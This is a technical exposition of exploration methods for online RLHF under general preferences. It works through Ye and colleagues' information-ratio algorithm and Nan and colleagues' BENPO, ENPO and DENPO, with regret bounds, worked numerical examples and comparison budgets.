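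The coefficient d is small only if comparing one pair of responses reveals something about many other pairs. If a class allows the preference for each pair to be unrelated to all others, earlier comparisons may not help predict the result for a new pair. A thousand responses to one prompt form 499,500 pairs, and d can be about that large. A bound stated in terms of d therefore relies on comparisons generalising across pairs.

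### From a small ratio to a good policy

If the capped squared ratios add up to at most d over T rounds, their average is at most d/T. Ye and colleagues choose T at least 2d, which makes the average at most ½. At least one round has a value no larger than the average, so in that round Γ² ≤ ½ and Γ ≤ 0.71. Because d increases with T, this works only if d eventually grows more slowly than T, as it does in the linear case.

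A small ratio is useful because the true preference function is one of the candidates in the supremum. Rearranging the definition gives

|P*(π ≻ π′) − P̂(π ≻ π′)| ≤ Γ(π, π′) × √(λ + past error of P*).

The square root is the estimation error, and the argument that defines the consistent set also bounds it. If the estimation error is 0.05 and the ratio is 0.71, the fitted model's win rate for π against π′ is wrong by at most 0.035. Ye and colleagues average each round's squared errors over its m comparisons, so the estimation error falls roughly as 1/√m. Larger batches therefore reduce the estimation error, but finding a small ratio takes more rounds.

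The error that matters is the main policy's dual gap. Let Ĵ be the score in the regularised game when P̂ replaces P*, and let π be the Nash policy of that fitted game. Then π scores at least ½ against every rival under Ĵ, including the true worst-case rival π′. Its dual gap satisfies

½ − J(π, π′) ≤ Ĵ(π, π′) − J(π, π′) = P̂(π ≻ π′) − P*(π ≻ π′),

since the KL penalties are the same in both games and cancel. The dual gap is therefore no larger than the error in one predicted win rate, which is at most the ratio times the estimation error.

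However, π′ is unknown. A small ratio for the policies the learner compared limits the uncertainty about the worst-case rival only if that rival is no more uncertain than the opponent the learner chose. An algorithm can ensure this by choosing the exploring policy with the largest ratio against the main policy.

### One good round and low regret

Ye and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the main policy has a dual gap of at most ε in at least one round, but it does not limit the gaps in the other rounds. If one policy out of 20 has a gap of 0.05 and the rest have gaps of 0.4, the guarantee holds for ε = 0.05, but the regret is 7.65 and the average gap is about 0.38. A regret bound that implied an average gap of at most 0.05 would rule this out.

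A developer who releases only one of 20 policies may not mind if the other 19 are poor, but still has to find the good one. Ye and colleagues propose choosing it with a validation set. But the dual gap depends on the worst-case rival, and if the 20 candidates are compared only with each other, there may be no policy among them that exposes their weaknesses. In theory, the learner could instead pick the round with the smallest ratio, because the bound on the dual gap is tightest there.

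Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, write that Ye and colleagues' result implies a regret bound of order √T. The theorem doesn't state one, but the argument behind it can produce one. Suppose that the learner makes one comparison per round and always chooses the most uncertain opponent. The dual gap is then at most the ratio times the estimation error in every round, and adding the rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

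regret ≤ estimation error × √(d·T),

provided that the limit on the estimation error is at least 1. In the example with a million functions and λ = 1, that limit is about 4. If d is 10, the average gap is at most 0.13 after 10,000 rounds and 0.013 after a million. Tong Zhang's 2023 textbook, which *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) quotes, builds this step into the definition of the eluder coefficient. There, d is the smallest number for which the total error on new points is at most the square root of d times the summed, regularised squared errors on past points.

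### Policy pairs and individual responses

The information ratio averages the disagreement over prompts and responses before taking its absolute value, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. In the linear example, with V = diag(101, 2) and two equally common prompts, the exploring policy's response could differ from the main policy's by (0, 1) on the first prompt and (0, −1) on the second. The average difference is then zero, so the policy pair scores zero, even though each comparison scores 0.71 on its own.

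This cancellation is harmless if the aim is only to predict the overall win rate, because an error in the second weight makes the prediction too high on one prompt and too low on the other, and the average is right. But the learner needs to know that weight to decide which response to give to each prompt, and a learner that explores using the averaged score has no reason to make the comparisons that would reveal it. The problem is smaller when the learner can choose the exploring policy freely, since it can pick responses whose differences point the same way on both prompts.

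Wu and colleagues measure uncertainty separately for each prompt and response pair:

U(x, a, b) = sup over P₁, P₂ of |P₁(a ≻ b) − P₂(a ≻ b)| / √(λ + Σ (P₁ − P₂)²),

where the sum covers the pairs already compared. Nothing can cancel, because there is no average in the numerator. P₁ and P₂ can be any two functions in the class, so U does not depend on the verdicts. Wu and colleagues add up the capped squares of U and call the largest possible total the eluder dimension, although it corresponds to what Ye and colleagues call the eluder coefficient. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also measures uncertainty for each response pair, under a Bradley–Terry model.

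Averaging gives the tighter guarantee because, as Xiong and colleagues show using Jensen's inequality, the score of an average feature difference is never larger than the average of the individual scores. Response-level uncertainty is easier to use in training because the developer can add it to or subtract it from each response's reward and then run an ordinary algorithm on the adjusted reward. An averaged score describes the whole policy and cannot be divided among its responses. Ye and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for fixed datasets.

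### The Bayesian information ratio

Russo and Van Roy use the name "information ratio" for a different quantity in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014). Their learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis about the rewards and updates these probabilities after each observation. The *Bayesian information ratio* in round t is

(expected regret in round t)² / (expected information gained about the best action).

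The information gained is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about which action is best, measured by entropy. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) interprets the ratio as the squared regret incurred per bit of information.

If the ratio never exceeds G, the expected regret in each round is at most the square root of G times that round's information gain. The total information gained cannot exceed H, the entropy at the start, because the learner cannot remove more uncertainty than it had. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

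expected regret over T rounds ≤ √(G·H·T).

Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. For this method, *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) reports that G is at most the number of actions when that number is finite. With eight actions, all equally likely to be the best, H is log 8, or 2.08. The expected regret over 1,000 rounds is then at most 129, an average of 0.13 per round.

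A large value of Ye and colleagues' ratio means that a comparison is worth making. The quality of the exploring policy's responses does not affect this ratio. A large Bayesian ratio, by contrast, means that the learner incurs a lot of regret for little information, so *information-directed sampling* chooses actions that minimize it. The Bayesian ratio also ignores information that cannot help identify the best action. If the learner already knows that two responses are terrible, finding out which is worse has no value unless the learner also finds out something about better responses.

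The Bayesian bound depends on the prior and limits regret averaged over it, whereas Ye and colleagues' guarantee holds for any true preference function in their class. According to *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024), there appears to be no universal way to define, without Bayesian assumptions, a version of the Bayesian ratio that is useful for choosing actions. General preferences add another difficulty because they can form cycles, which have no single best action. The Nash policy is the natural replacement, but it is a probability distribution that can vary continuously, so its entropy may be infinite unless the learner uses an approximation.

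### Large neural networks

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty measure has no closed form for a general neural network. The linear formula works because the disagreement between two reward functions is linear in the difference between their weights, so one matrix summarises all past comparisons. A neural network's outputs are not linear in its weights, so to find the supremum, the learner would have to search for weights that fit the old comparisons while changing the prediction for the new pair as much as possible. This effectively means training a network for each candidate pair, with no guarantee of finding the maximum.

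Even the exact value of the ratio might not help, because a large enough network can memorise the recorded comparisons and still make almost any prediction about an unseen pair. The ratio would then be close to its upper limit for nearly every new pair and would not distinguish a reworded answer from a completely new one. Ordinary training may rarely produce such networks, but the supremum is taken over every function in the class.

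The Bayesian ratio avoids this problem by giving implausible functions little weight, but it requires a probability distribution over billions of parameters. The learner would have to update that distribution after each batch and then estimate how much each possible verdict would reveal about the best policy. Neither step has an exact formula for a large network. One workaround is to freeze the network and apply the linear formula to its last layer of features, which ignores any uncertainty about the features themselves. Another is to use a small ensemble, which can miss errors that all its members share.

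## The case for a second policy that seeks uncertainty

Even a learner that could compute the information ratio exactly would have to decide which policies should produce the comparisons. A single policy can hardly give users the best responses the learner knows of and also produce the responses of unclear merit that the learner needs to learn from. Ye and colleagues therefore use two policies. The main policy is the Nash policy of the current fitted game, with no allowance for uncertainty. The exploring policy, which they call the enhancer, serves only to show where the fit might be wrong.

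Using a separate policy for exploration simplifies the computation. The usual alternative, optimism, adds an uncertainty term to the main policy's objective, so the learner must solve a game with altered payoffs in every round. With two policies, the main policy's problem remains the ordinary regularised game, and existing methods such as the self-play loss can approximate its solution.

### One round, step by step

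Ye and colleagues named their algorithm *Optimistic Equilibrium Learning from Human Feedback*. It takes as input a class of N candidate preference functions, a class of policies, the KL weight β, and the constant λ from the information ratio. Each of its T rounds has four steps.

1. **Fit.** The learner finds P̂, the candidate that makes all earlier verdicts most likely.
2. **Solve.** It computes the Nash policy of the game in which P̂ replaces the true preferences. This is the main policy.
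3. **Explore.** Among all policies in the class, it chooses the one with the largest information ratio against the main policy.
4. **Compare.** It draws m prompts, takes one response to each from either policy, and asks the oracle for one verdict per pair.

After the last round, the learner uses a validation set to choose one of the T main policies.

In the third step, the learner estimates the ratio from the pairs it has recorded. The first round has no recorded pairs, so the denominator is √λ for every candidate. The exploring policy is then the one for which the candidate functions' predictions of its win rate against the main policy differ most.

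To illustrate these steps with the A–B–C cycle, suppose again that the learner has seen only A–B and B–C comparisons and wrongly estimates that A has a 0.94 chance of beating C. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the Nash policy of this fitted game outputs A 94% of the time, B 5% and C 1%. The ratio is largest for an exploring policy that always outputs C, because the data include no A–C comparisons. In a batch of 1,000 prompts, about 940 pairs then compare A with C, and C wins about 750 of them. The next fit reproduces the cycle, and its Nash policy mixes the three responses equally.

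### The guarantee and its budget

The theorem gives settings under which at least one main policy has a dual gap of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Let d be the eluder coefficient and L = log(2TN/δ). The settings are

- T = the smallest number of rounds that is at least 2d,
- m = 18·T·L/ε² comparisons per round,
- λ = 2·T·L/m, which works out at ε²/9.

With d = 10, ε = 0.1, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, T is 20, L is 20.5, and m is 18 × 20 × 20.5/0.01, or about 738,000. The whole run takes 14.8 million comparisons. The table shows how this total changes when one of these numbers changes and the others stay fixed.

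| Setting | Rounds | Comparisons per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10, ε = 0.1, N = 10⁶ | 20 | 738,000 | 14.8 million |
| ε = 0.05 | 20 | 2.95 million | 59 million |
| d = 20 | 40 | 1.53 million | 61 million |
| N = 10¹² | 20 | 1.24 million | 24.7 million |

The class size matters least because it appears inside a logarithm. The eluder coefficient appears in both the number of rounds and the size of each batch.

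A coefficient of 10 is also optimistic. Here λ is only 0.0011, so in the linear formula a single feature can produce ten comparisons that each score 1. The first has a squared feature difference of λ, and the squared difference doubles with each later comparison. An algorithm that always picks the largest ratio would instead start with the largest feature difference available, so it might need far fewer rounds than the theorem allows for. But the worst sequence determines T in the theorem.

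The proof first bounds the fitting error. With high probability, the average squared error of P̂ on one round's comparisons is at most L/m, which adds up to at most ε²/18 over T rounds. The learner estimates the ratio from recorded pairs, so the estimate also contains sampling noise. Setting λ to twice the bound on that noise keeps the estimated ratio within a factor √2 of the true one. By the averaging argument in the previous section, some round has a true ratio of at most 0.71, so its estimated ratio is at most 1.

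In that round, no rival, including the unknown worst-case one, has a larger estimated ratio than the exploring policy. The dual gap is therefore at most the estimation error. For ε = 0.1, that error is at most √(0.0011 + 0.0006), or about 0.041, which is well below the target. Ye and colleagues use a looser constant and get a bound of exactly 0.1.

The stated budget is sufficient, but its batch size may be larger than necessary. The batch size includes a factor of T because the proof bounds the error of each round separately and then adds the bounds. Maximum likelihood fits all rounds together, so a joint bound on the total error would probably remove most of that factor, cutting the example from 738,000 comparisons per round to tens of thousands.

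The number of rounds is harder to reduce. The exploring policy stays the same throughout a batch and maximises a single ratio, so most of the batch provides information about one uncertainty. In the A–B–C example, 1,000 verdicts settle whether C beats A, and the remaining 737,000 would add little. A learner may need ten rounds to resolve ten unrelated uncertainties, however large the batches are, unless it divides each batch among several exploring policies.

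Finding the good round in the validation step takes comparatively few verdicts. The learner needs about 119,000, less than a sixth of one batch, to estimate all 190 win rates among 20 main policies with a standard error of 0.02. Contests among the main policies may not reveal their weaknesses, so the 20 exploring policies are sensible extra opponents. The learner chose each of them because the outcome of its contest with a main policy was uncertain.

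### Keeping the exploring policy close

Without further restrictions, the exploring policy could choose nonsense. A random string of characters resembles nothing in the training data, so candidate functions may disagree about it more than about any sensible answer. The judge's verdicts on it would reduce the learner's uncertainty, but only about responses that no good policy would give.

Ye and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which limits the third step to policies π that satisfy

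β·KL(π‖main policy) ≤ r·Γ̂(main policy, π),

where Γ̂ is the estimated ratio and r is a bound on the estimation error. The right-hand side is then a bound on how wrong the fitted win rate against π could be. The published condition adds the main policy's ratio against itself, but that term is zero because every candidate function gives a policy an even chance against itself.

This condition keeps the rival that matters. The main policy is the Nash policy of the fitted game, and for any rival π′ its fitted score is exactly

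½ + β·KL(π′‖main policy).

So a rival that differs more from the main policy scores worse under P̂. Under the true preferences, the main policy scores at most ½ against the worst-case rival. Its fitted score against that rival is therefore too high by at least β·KL(π′‖main policy). The penalties are the same in both games, so the whole excess is an error in the predicted win rate. That error cannot exceed r·Γ̂, so the worst-case rival satisfies the condition.

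In the A–B–C example, the policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of 4.5 from the main policy, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 0.45. The possible error in the win rate is about 0.70, so the learner may use this policy. A policy that always gives a string the main policy would produce with probability e⁻³⁰⁰ has a divergence of 300. Multiplying by β gives 30, which is far more than any error in a win rate could be, so the learner can't use that policy. As comparisons accumulate and the possible error shrinks, the exploring policy has to move closer to the main one. If the error is at most 0.1, the divergence can be at most 1.

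It is unclear how tight this limit would be in practice, because Ye and colleagues set r to √(2TL/m) in the theorem, √(TL/m) in its proof and √(L/m) in the analysis of the restricted version. In the 20-round example, the largest of these values is more than six times the smallest.

The restriction also yields a guarantee for the exploring policy, which matters if users see both responses. If the main policy's gap is ε, the exploring policy's gap is of order √ε, so a gap of 0.01 for the main policy corresponds to one of order 0.1 for the exploring policy. The required batch size grows with the fourth power of B, the largest absolute value of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) for any policy in the class. Raising B from 1 to 10 multiplies the required batch size by 10,000, and log-ratios for long responses can be much larger than 10.

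### The tournament as a stand-in

The learner cannot compute Γ̂ exactly for a neural network in either version. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues replaced the third step with *rejection sampling*. They drew n = 4 responses from the main policy for each prompt, ran a tournament among them, and used the winner as the exploring policy's response.

Choosing the winner from n samples of the main policy keeps the exploring policy close to the main one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the learner ranks the samples by reward, the KL divergence between the winner's distribution and the main policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. When preferences are cyclic, the divergence is still at most log n, or 1.39 for n = 4, because the winner is one of n draws and so no response can become more than n times as likely as it is under the main policy.

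The tournament does not measure uncertainty, so its winner may not be an uncertain response. In the A–B–C example, the fitted model ranks C last. If that model decides the tournament, C wins only when all four samples are C, which almost never happens. The second response is then nearly always A, and A–C pairs appear only when the main policy gives C, on about 1% of prompts. Two ordinary draws from the main policy would produce them on 2%. The tournament therefore halves the number of comparisons that would expose the error, while the exploring policy it replaces would raise their share to 94%.

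The outcome depends on who judges the tournament. Ye and colleagues write that the true oracle ranks the samples, although their Bradley–Terry example uses the learned reward. An oracle would usually prefer C to A, so C would win most tournaments it entered. But C appears among four samples only about 4% of the time, which limits A–C pairs to about 5% of prompts. The tournament also requires three extra verdicts per prompt, which are cheap when a language model judges, as in their simulation, but would quadruple the cost of judging with humans.

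Linear rewards lead to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, the learner has made 100 comparisons along the first feature and one along the second. If the fitted reward depends only on the first feature, the tournament selects responses that score high on it, and the differences in the second feature are as random as before. The tournament helps the learner learn about the second feature only if the fitted reward already gives that feature some weight.

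Comparing winners with ordinary samples still makes sense because a policy in training shifts towards the responses that its preference model ranks highly, so mistakes about those responses will soon matter most. These responses may also be rare in earlier data, and therefore uncertain. Tournament sampling can thus improve coverage of the next policy's responses without deliberately seeking uncertainty. Ye and colleagues call it a heuristic, and their theorem does not cover it, so a good result with tournament sampling is not evidence that maximising the information ratio works.

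### Earlier work with reward scores

The pairing of a main agent with an enhancer predates the work on general preferences. Xiong and colleagues use it under the assumption that the reward in a Bradley–Terry model is a weighted sum of known features. They also analyse a hybrid setting, in which the learner starts from an existing dataset and adds batches of new comparisons.

Both halves of the method are easier when there is a reward score with known features. The best policy then has the closed form that DPO relies on, so there is no game to solve, and the uncertainty can be measured with the matrix formula from the previous section. Finding the best exploring policy is still difficult when the responses are long texts, and in practice Xiong and colleagues built the enhancer from variants of the main policy.

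*Human-in-the-loop* (2022), an earlier paper by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, also has the learner choose pairs of policies to compare. Xiong and colleagues credit it with the first results for online RLHF with general function approximation, where the reward need not be linear or fit in a table. Its objective has no KL penalty. Unlike both papers, Ye and colleagues allow cyclic preferences and use the regularised game, so their fitted model can be correct about the A–B–C cycle once the exploring policy has uncovered it.

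### Exploring response by response

An exploring policy uses one way of answering for a whole batch, and errors of opposite sign on different prompts can cancel in its information ratio. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by choosing the second response separately for each prompt. Its algorithm, Bonus-Explorer Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (BENPO), makes one comparison per round.

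The first two steps are the same as before: fit P̂ by maximum likelihood and solve for its Nash policy. The learner then draws one prompt x and one response y from that policy. For every possible opponent y′ it computes the bonus

min(1, √γ·U(x, y, y′)), where γ = 4·log(2TN/δ) + λ.

U is the response-level uncertainty from the previous section. The learner picks the y′ with the largest bonus, asks for one verdict and starts again. With high probability, the bonus is an upper bound on P̂'s error for that pair.

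If d now denotes the eluder coefficient for individual responses, the total dual gap over T rounds is at most of order d·log(TN/δ)/β. This bound grows like log T if d stays constant, compared with √T from the argument in the previous section. In a linear model, d grows like log T, so the bound grows like (log T)². The guarantee covers the average over all rounds, so the learner doesn't depend on finding a single good round.

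The improvement comes from the KL penalty. Let g be the dual gap of the main policy, e the typical size of the largest error that P̂ makes about its responses, and D the distance between the main policy and its best rival (the sum of the absolute differences in probability). An error in the preferences can mislead the learner only to the extent that the rival behaves differently, so

g ≤ e·D.

The penalty also makes the game curved. A rival at distance D from the main policy would not be the best one unless it gained at least a certain amount, which gives

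g ≥ (β/2)·D².

Combining the two inequalities gives g ≤ 2e²/β, which bounds the gap in terms of the squared error. The eluder coefficient directly limits the sum of squared errors. The earlier argument bounded the gap by the error itself, which introduced the factor √T.

The squared bound is the smaller of the two only when the error e is below β/2. With β = 0.1 and e = 0.01, it limits the gap to 0.002, while the other bound limits it to 0.01. With β = 0.01 and e = 0.05, the squared bound is 0.5, which is no help because the other bound already limits the gap to 0.05.

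The explicit constants in the proof by Nan and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how much data the two algorithms need. For d = 10, a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the average dual gap falls below 0.1 after about 500,000 comparisons, against 14.8 million for the batch algorithm. For a gap of 0.01, the figures are 5.3 million and 1.5 billion. The two algorithms define d differently and use different values of λ, so these ratios are only indicative. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.001, the order reverses for a gap of 0.1, because the 500,000 comparisons rise to about 57 million. Nan and colleagues used similarly small KL weights, between about 0.0006 and 0.0025, in language-model experiments with another of their algorithms.

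BENPO also needs far more computation per comparison. The 500,000 comparisons in the example require 500,000 rounds, and Nan and colleagues assume that the learner can solve three problems exactly in each of them:

- a maximum-likelihood fit over the whole class of preference functions,
- the minimax problem that defines the Nash policy,
- a search for the largest bonus over all responses to the prompt, with a search over pairs of preference functions for each response.

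The batch algorithm requires the first two only 20 times in its example. The third can't realistically be implemented for text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 400 tokens. A developer could score a few sampled candidates with a small ensemble, but the proof depends on finding the most uncertain response, and a rare response such as C may not be in the sample.

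According to Nan and colleagues, every known method with logarithmic regret in this setting relies on a minimax solver, and it is an open question whether a method without one can achieve the same rate. They present BENPO as a theoretical result. Their main algorithm gives up the logarithmic rate to avoid needing a minimax solver or a separate preference model, and it looks for uncertainty in the policies themselves.

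## The case for adversarial exploration without a preference model

A learner doesn't have to solve the whole preference game in every round. It can take a small step from the current policy towards responses that beat it, and then repeat. *Mirror descent* is a standard way of doing this. From a current policy π it computes a new policy π⁺:

π⁺(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(ηβ) · π(y)^(1−ηβ) · exp(η·P(y ≻ π)).

P(y ≻ π) is the probability that response y beats a response from π. The first factor pulls the new policy towards the reference policy, the second keeps it close to the current policy, and the third favours responses that beat the current policy's. The *step size* η controls how far the policy moves. It is not the inverse KL weight that other papers also call η.

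In the A–B–C cycle with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, suppose the current policy gives A 94% of the time, B 5% and C 1%. C then wins 77% of comparisons against this policy, A wins 51% and B wins 22%. One step with η = 0.19 raises C's share from 1% to 1.14%.

If the learner instead jumps to the best response to the current policy at each step, the policies cycle indefinitely. The first best response gives C 92% of the time, the best response to that policy gives B 91% of the time, and the next one gives mostly A. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses mirror descent to avoid this kind of instability. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the same reason for using a similar step to train image generators.

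The small steps converge to the Nash policy if the preferences are known. Nan and colleagues prove that when η is at most 4β/(1 + 4β²), each exact step reduces the KL divergence of the current policy from the Nash policy by at least a fraction ηβ. They set η to half that limit. For β = 0.1, this gives η = 0.19, and the divergence halves at least once every 36 rounds. For β = 0.01, it gives η = 0.02, and halving may take about 3,500 rounds.

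### From a step to a loss on pairs

Computing π⁺ directly would require a sum over all possible responses, as in DPO. Taking the difference between two responses removes that sum. Let

g(y) = log π⁺(y) − ηβ·log π₀(y) − (1 − ηβ)·log π(y).

For an exact mirror-descent step, any two responses a and b satisfy

g(a) − g(b) = η·[P(a ≻ π) − P(b ≻ π)].

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' algorithm, called INPO after their paper's title, trains a policy to satisfy this equation. In each round it draws both responses to a prompt from the current policy, asks the judge for one verdict, and minimises

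INPO loss = [g(winner) − g(loser) − η/2]².

A single verdict shows only which of two responses won, but the equation contains win rates against the whole policy. The squared loss uses targets of +η/2 and −η/2. As in IPO, it averages them over opponents drawn from the policy, which gives the required difference. The learner therefore doesn't need to estimate a win rate or fit a preference model.

When η = 1/β, the current policy drops out of g and the target becomes 1/(2β). The loss is then the IPO loss with the current policy as opponent, and its exact minimiser is the best response that produced the cycle above. At η = 0.19 the target is only 0.096, compared with 5 for IPO at β = 0.1.

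INPO is also easy to run because it needs only ordinary samples from the current model. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) explains that Nash-MD, the earlier mirror-descent method of Munos and colleagues, needs samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies. But INPO samples passively, and in the example only about 2% of pairs contain C. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove convergence for exact mirror-descent steps with known preferences, which does not address the problem of finding C. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/β.

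### One round of ENPO

Nan and colleagues add exploration to the mirror-descent step. Round t of their algorithm, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), has three steps.

1. **Collect.** The learner draws t pairs of responses, with one response in each pair from the policy before the current one and the other from the explorer chosen in the previous round. It adds them to the pairs from all earlier rounds. For every stored response it then draws t opponents from the current policy and asks for a verdict against each. The share of wins estimates the response's win rate against the current policy.
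2. **Update.** It fits g(a) − g(b) to η times the difference in estimated win rates, using all stored pairs. It also adds a term that rewards the new policy for giving high probability to t fresh responses from the current policy.
3. **Explore.** It searches for the explorer whose responses the stored pairs leave most uncertain.

The learner uses each stored pair of responses only to compare their win rates against the current policy. It does not ask the judge to compare the two responses with each other.

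ENPO handles cycles without a preference model. Given only A–B and B–C comparisons, an ensemble of DPO policies could not reveal that C beats A, but ENPO only needs C to be stored in any pair. If the current policy mostly produces A, most new comparisons involving C are against A. C then wins about 77% of its comparisons overall, so the next update makes C more likely. The explorer's task is to get responses like C into the store.

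### The explorer's ratio

The third step needs a measure of uncertainty that uses only policies. Let πₜ be the policy that the learner has just computed, and let π′ be an alternative policy from the same class. Their disagreement about a response is

D(y) = log πₜ(y) − log π′(y).

The learner chooses the explorer and the alternative together to maximise

[average D over the previous policy's responses − average D over the explorer's responses]² / (λ + past disagreement).

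The past disagreement is the average of (D(a) − D(b))² over each round's stored pairs, summed over rounds. It is small when πₜ and π′ assign similar relative odds to the responses the learner has already collected.

Suppose the previous policy always gives A, and the odds of C over A are about 20 times as high under π′ as under πₜ, while the odds of B over A are the same under both. D then differs by 3 between A and C. If no stored pair contains C and λ = 1, an explorer that always gives C scores 3²/1 = 9. One round of A–C pairs lowers the score to 9/10, and ten rounds lower it to 9/91, or about 0.1.

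This is close to the square of Ye and colleagues' information ratio, with policies in place of preference functions.

| Part of the ratio | Information ratio | ENPO |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | Fitted preference function | Newly updated policy |
| Alternative | Another preference function | Another policy |
| Disagreement | Difference in predicted win rate | Difference in relative log-probabilities |
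| New comparison | Main policy against exploring policy | Previous policy against explorer |
| Past data | Squared disagreement on past policy pairs | Squared disagreement on stored pairs |

Two predicted win rates can differ by at most 1, but relative log-probabilities can differ by hundreds for long responses. An explorer that uses relative log-probabilities may therefore favour a response because the policies assign it tiny probabilities that differ by a large factor, even if the judge's preference is easy to predict.

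As with the information ratio, errors of opposite sign on different prompts can cancel. Nan and colleagues' other algorithm, BENPO, avoids this problem, but it requires a fitted preference model and an exact game solver. ENPO needs neither, though it searches over two policies at once, which is also a hard optimisation problem for large networks.

### Pessimistic updates and optimistic sampling

Nan and colleagues call the update "pessimistic exploitation" and the choice of explorer "optimistic exploration". The first name refers to the term that rewards the new policy for reproducing the current policy's responses. This term is, on average and up to a constant, a penalty on KL(current policy‖new policy), so the penalty grows when the new policy makes the current policy's common responses unlikely. XPO, a reward-based method, uses a likelihood term with the opposite sign, which makes responses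 from the reference policy less likely to encourage the trained policy to produce different ones.

"Conservative" might be a better word than "pessimistic" for this term, because it contains no estimate of uncertainty, whereas the cautious algorithm for fixed datasets depends on one. In ENPO, "optimistic" refers to the assumption that uncertain responses are worth trying. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* uses the word in an unrelated sense, for a version of mirror descent that predicts the next gradient.

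Nan and colleagues give two reasons for separating the roles. First, a response's win rate depends on the current policy, so the learning target moves, and extra conservatism keeps the updates stable. Second, optimism can waste comparisons in a game, because a response may be very uncertain without affecting the best strategy.

The proof splits the error of an update into an error on responses that the current policy already gives and an error on responses that some unknown rival policy would give. The likelihood term limits the first error. The explorer limits the second, because its ratio is the largest of any policy in the class, including the rival's. Ye and colleagues' proof uses their exploring policy in the same way.

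### The regret theorem

The theorem rests on four assumptions.

- The class of policies is finite and contains both the reference policy and the Nash policy.
- If a policy is in the class, so is the result of an exact mirror-descent step from it, unless the policy is already very close to the Nash policy.
- The log-ratio of any two policies in the class, for any response, is at most V/β in absolute value, where V is a constant of at least 1.
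- The probabilities that a beats b and that b beats a add up to one.

The second assumption largely serves the same purpose as the correct preference model in Ye and colleagues' theorem. ENPO removes the separate preference model, but its policy class must still be rich enough to encode the judge's true win rates, because each step depends on them.

Under these assumptions, with η = 2β/(1 + 4β²) and probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found has a dual gap of at most

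[(1 + 2e^(η(2V+1)))/η] × [V/(βT) + 20·√(S·λ/T)]

after T rounds, or a separate term of order 1/√T if that is larger. The second term allows for rounds in which the policy is close to the Nash policy and the exact next step is missing from the class. S is the larger of 1 and the *sequential extrapolation coefficient*, which plays the part of the eluder coefficient and limits the total of the explorer's ratios over all rounds.

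Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap falls as 1/√T. As the penalty weakens, the bound grows roughly as 1/β² rather than exponentially in 1/β, and Nan and colleagues call this "sample efficiency". They also say the result answers a question Lee and colleagues left open about whether an efficient algorithm can rely on mirror-descent steps alone.

The coefficient S may still be enormous. Nan and colleagues bound it by a coverage coefficient times a logarithm of T. The coverage coefficient is small if one distribution over response pairs can represent the pairs that any two policies in the class would produce. With K possible responses to each prompt, it is at most K², or 9 for three responses. For long texts, this bound is too large to be useful unless the policies in the class give similar responses.

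The regret in the theorem is also more lenient than a sum of dual gaps, because it compares all the learner's policies with one fixed rival, while the dual gap allows a new worst-case rival in every round. Suppose a learner always gives A in one round, B in the next and C in the third. Without a KL penalty, the three dual gaps add up to 0.9, but no fixed rival wins more than half the time on average, so the theorem's regret is zero.

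A developer can benefit from the lenient kind of regret by storing all T policies and picking one uniformly at random for each request. In the example, this equal mixture is the Nash policy. But if the exact next step may be missing near the Nash policy, the theorem covers only the best of the individual policies and their mixture. To identify it, the learner needs a reliable way to estimate dual gaps.

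### The number of comparisons

In round t, the learner has stored 1 + 2 + … + t pairs, which contain t(t + 1) responses. It compares each response with t opponents, so the round requires t²(t + 1) verdicts, or about a million in round 100. The total number of verdicts is 3,410 for 10 rounds, 25.8 million for 100 and 251 billion for 1,000.

Halving ENPO's bound on the gap takes about four times as many rounds, but about 256 times as many comparisons, because the total number of comparisons grows as the fourth power of T. Ye and colleagues' batch algorithm needs four times as many comparisons to halve its target gap. Both results lead to regret of order √T in suitable settings, but ENPO's T counts rounds of very different sizes. With n comparisons, ENPO's bound on the gap falls only as n^(−1/8), ignoring logarithms.

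The theorem's constants are also unfavourable. Suppose β = 0.1, V = 1, δ = 0.05, S = 1 and the class contains a million policies. For 100 rounds, the theorem sets λ at about 4.6 million, while each round of stored pairs adds at most 400 to the past disagreement. The stored pairs therefore change the explorer's ratio by less than 1%. The dual gap of any policy in this class is at most 1.5, but the theorem's bound falls below 1.5 only once T exceeds two trillion. The theorem would not apply to the far smaller λ that a developer would choose.

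Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the batch size, and better sampling might reduce it considerably. ENPO needs so many verdicts partly because it does not fit a preference model. When the current policy changes, every stored win rate is out of date, and ENPO has to query the judge again. A preference model could predict the new win rates from old verdicts. Avoiding the model makes more sense when the judge is itself an inexpensive model, as in Nan and colleagues' experiments, than when people give the verdicts.

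### DENPO, the practical version

Direct ENPO (DENPO) keeps the conservative update and replaces the computationally demanding parts of the algorithm. To estimate the difference in win rates for a pair of responses, it draws a third response from the current policy and checks whether each of the two beats it. The estimate is the difference between the two results, which is 1, 0 or −1. Single results are noisy, but the squared loss averages them, and Nan and colleagues prove that its expected value differs from the loss with exact win rates only by a constant.

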